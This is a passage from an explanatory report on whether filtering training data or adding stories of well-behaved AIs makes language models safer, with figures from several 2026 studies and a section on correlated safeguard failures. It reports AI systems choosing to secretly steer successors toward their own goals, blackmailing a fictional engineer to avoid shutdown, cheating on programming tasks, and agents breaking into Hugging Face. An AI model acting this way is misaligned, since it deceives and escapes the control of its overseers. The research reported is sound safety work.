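EleutherAI noticed the difference when it compared its own results with two studies that had filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text. After safety training, the filtered models in those studies were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on the harmful text. EleutherAI ran further attacks on models from one of the studies and found that the filtered versions were not consistently harder to retrain. Prompts that contained several examples of the unwanted behaviour also got the filtered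 versions to produce it.

EleutherAI's speculative explanation is that a model needs precise knowledge to answer a virology question, but not to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request. It can pick up those tendencies from all sorts of text, and may even need some exposure to bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. The same reasoning would apply to whether a model follows a set of principles. If this is right, developers can make a model ignorant by removing text, but may need to keep some of that text and add more to make it behave well.

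*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly, using text about AI. The internet contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on them might learn that AI assistants are supposed to behave this way and do so itself, an effect known as self-fulfilling misalignment.

The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. For one model, they filtered out nearly all discussion of AI, which removed 9.3% of the documents in the main phase of training. They trained two others on the unfiltered text plus extra documents written by language models, which made up about 1% of the training data. One model's extra documents showed AI systems behaving badly when faced with a high-stakes choice, and the other's showed them behaving well.

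The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model has to design its own successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the model's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any training as an assistant. The extra documents covered situations like those in the first column of results, but the researchers wrote none for the questions in the second column.

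| Training data | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped far more, even though the training data still included all the usual stories about dangerous AI. Both models were then trained identically as assistants and instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained with the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model, but it averaged about four percentage points lower on seven tests of general ability. Adding the examples only near the end of training worked nearly as well and lowered the average by about two points.

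This is convincing evidence that training text can change how a model answers questions about AI behaviour. It is much less certain that it changes what a capable agent would do, because the models only chose between two written options and never had to act on them. Tice and colleagues also found that the good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving risky advice, makes a model behave badly in general.

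In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained a larger model, about the size of o4-mini, on some of the same documents. They then trained it to reason about mathematics and code, with no separate safety training. On the multiple-choice scenarios, the version trained on documents about well-behaved AIs still did best, though by less than in the original study. On more realistic conversations, it did about as well as the version trained on documents about badly behaved AIs, and both did at least as well as a version trained on neither. When the models worked as agents, for example on programming problems that they could solve only by cheating, the average differences were not significant.

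OpenAI suggests that the documents may mainly have made AI safety more prominent, regardless of how the stories ended, and cautions that 340 million tokens may have been too little text. The result still weakens the case for expecting a few good examples to keep a powerful agent honest.

Anthropic had more success when it trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave, together with stories about admirable AIs (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). In a test where Claude models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down, this training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Improvements of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning in the paper's experiments.

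They also compared ways of teaching by example. Training on about 10,000 conversations in which the AI turned down an unethical opportunity only lowered the average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests from 22% to 15%. When the replies also discussed the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues warn against relying on examples that closely resemble the test, because these can improve the score without making the model behave better elsewhere. A developer who used such examples could no longer rely on the test to detect misbehaviour, much as a developer who trains a model to fail WMDP may learn little from its score about what it still knows.

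The two companies' results don't flatly contradict each other, because their documents and tests differed. Anthropic's documents described a particular character and its reasons, while OpenAI's described fictional AIs making choices. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models could adopt different values from identical fine-tuning if they had first been trained on documents about different sets of principles, which gives some support to the idea that the documents' content matters.

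None of this training removes an ability. A model trained not to blackmail an engineer is still able to do it, and anyone with the weights could try to undo the training. Training a model to behave better is therefore a poor substitute for removing knowledge from an open-weight model that might help build a weapon. It is more useful against misalignment because it applies, at least in principle, to ways of causing harm that nobody has thought of.

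### When good examples contain bad ideas

The two approaches can call for opposite treatment of the same text. Roger wants most models to know nothing about why an AI might fake good behaviour. Tice and colleagues got their best results from documents in which an AI often considers a misaligned action, including why it is tempting, and then decides against it.

The explanation may be worth including for a model whose disposition is still forming, since a model that has never encountered the temptation may not recognise it. But if the model became misaligned for some other reason, it would have learned ways to misbehave from the same documents. Tice and colleagues suggest a compromise in which developers add good examples, put existing accounts of misbehaviour in a better context, and filter out selected details, such as how companies monitor a model's written reasoning.

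O'Brien points out that, without filtering, future models will train on detailed accounts of how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He is unsure how much this would help a misaligned model. Human defenders also need these accounts to prevent another break-in. Keeping them off the internet would make that harder, but filtering them out of one model's training data would not.

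In comments from 2026, O'Brien, who also worked on *Alignment Pretraining*, says the team did not make filtering a central recommendation because adding good examples worked much better. He thinks self-fulfilling misalignment is real but is unsure that it is the most important risk. That seems a sensible reading of the evidence, and it still allows developers to filter the most operational details without removing the whole subject of AI safety from a model's training data.

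### One mistake, two failures

Using the same evidence to argue that a model is safe from both misuse and misalignment saves work, but one mistake can undermine both arguments. For example, a company might conclude from its tests that a model has no useful knowledge of pathogens, and so relax its checks on users and give the model more freedom to act on its own. If the tests had missed some of that knowledge, neither decision would be justified.

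Suppose the company's protection against misuse and its protection against misalignment each have a 10% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%

If both rest entirely on the claim that the model lacks the knowledge, and that claim has a 10% chance of being false, they fail together 10% of the time. Partial overlap is nearly as bad. Say there is a 5% chance that a shared assumption is false, and each protection can also fail for reasons of its own, so that its total chance of failure is still 10%. Each then has about a 5.3% chance of failing when the shared assumption is true, and the chance that both fail is:

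0.05 + (0.95 × 0.053 × 0.053) ≈ 5.3%

That is about five times the figure for independent protections.

Sharing a premise lowers the chance that at least one protection fails, from 19% if the protections are independent to 10% if they fully share one. But when a fully shared premise is wrong, both protections fail at once. This matters most if the harms make each other worse, as they might if a misaligned model helped a malicious user and the company had stopped watching either.

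Two safeguards against the same danger provide less protection when they share the same gaps. For example, a company might filter its training data using a red team's list of dangerous topics, then build a classifier to block questions about the topics on that list. Both safeguards would miss anything the red team left out.

Dung and Mai apply this reasoning to AI alignment in general. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail only once in ten billion times, but if they always failed in the same circumstances, ten would be no better than one. They examined seven alignment techniques, such as training on human feedback and having AIs debate each other, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many failure modes. They didn't assess removing weapons knowledge, but two of the failures on their list apply to it fairly directly. Developers may reject a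 technique because it makes models more expensive or less capable (the "safety tax"), and a technique may stop working once models become capable enough.

They also argue that a less reliable safeguard can be the better one to add if it fails for different reasons. Suppose removal fails 10% of the time. If a second safeguard fails only 5% of the time, but always when removal has also failed, there is a 5% chance that both fail. With a monitor that fails 20% of the time for unrelated reasons, that chance is 2%. A company that already relies on removal might therefore gain more from a mediocre monitor that doesn't depend on assumptions about what the model knows than from another, better test of the model's virology knowledge.
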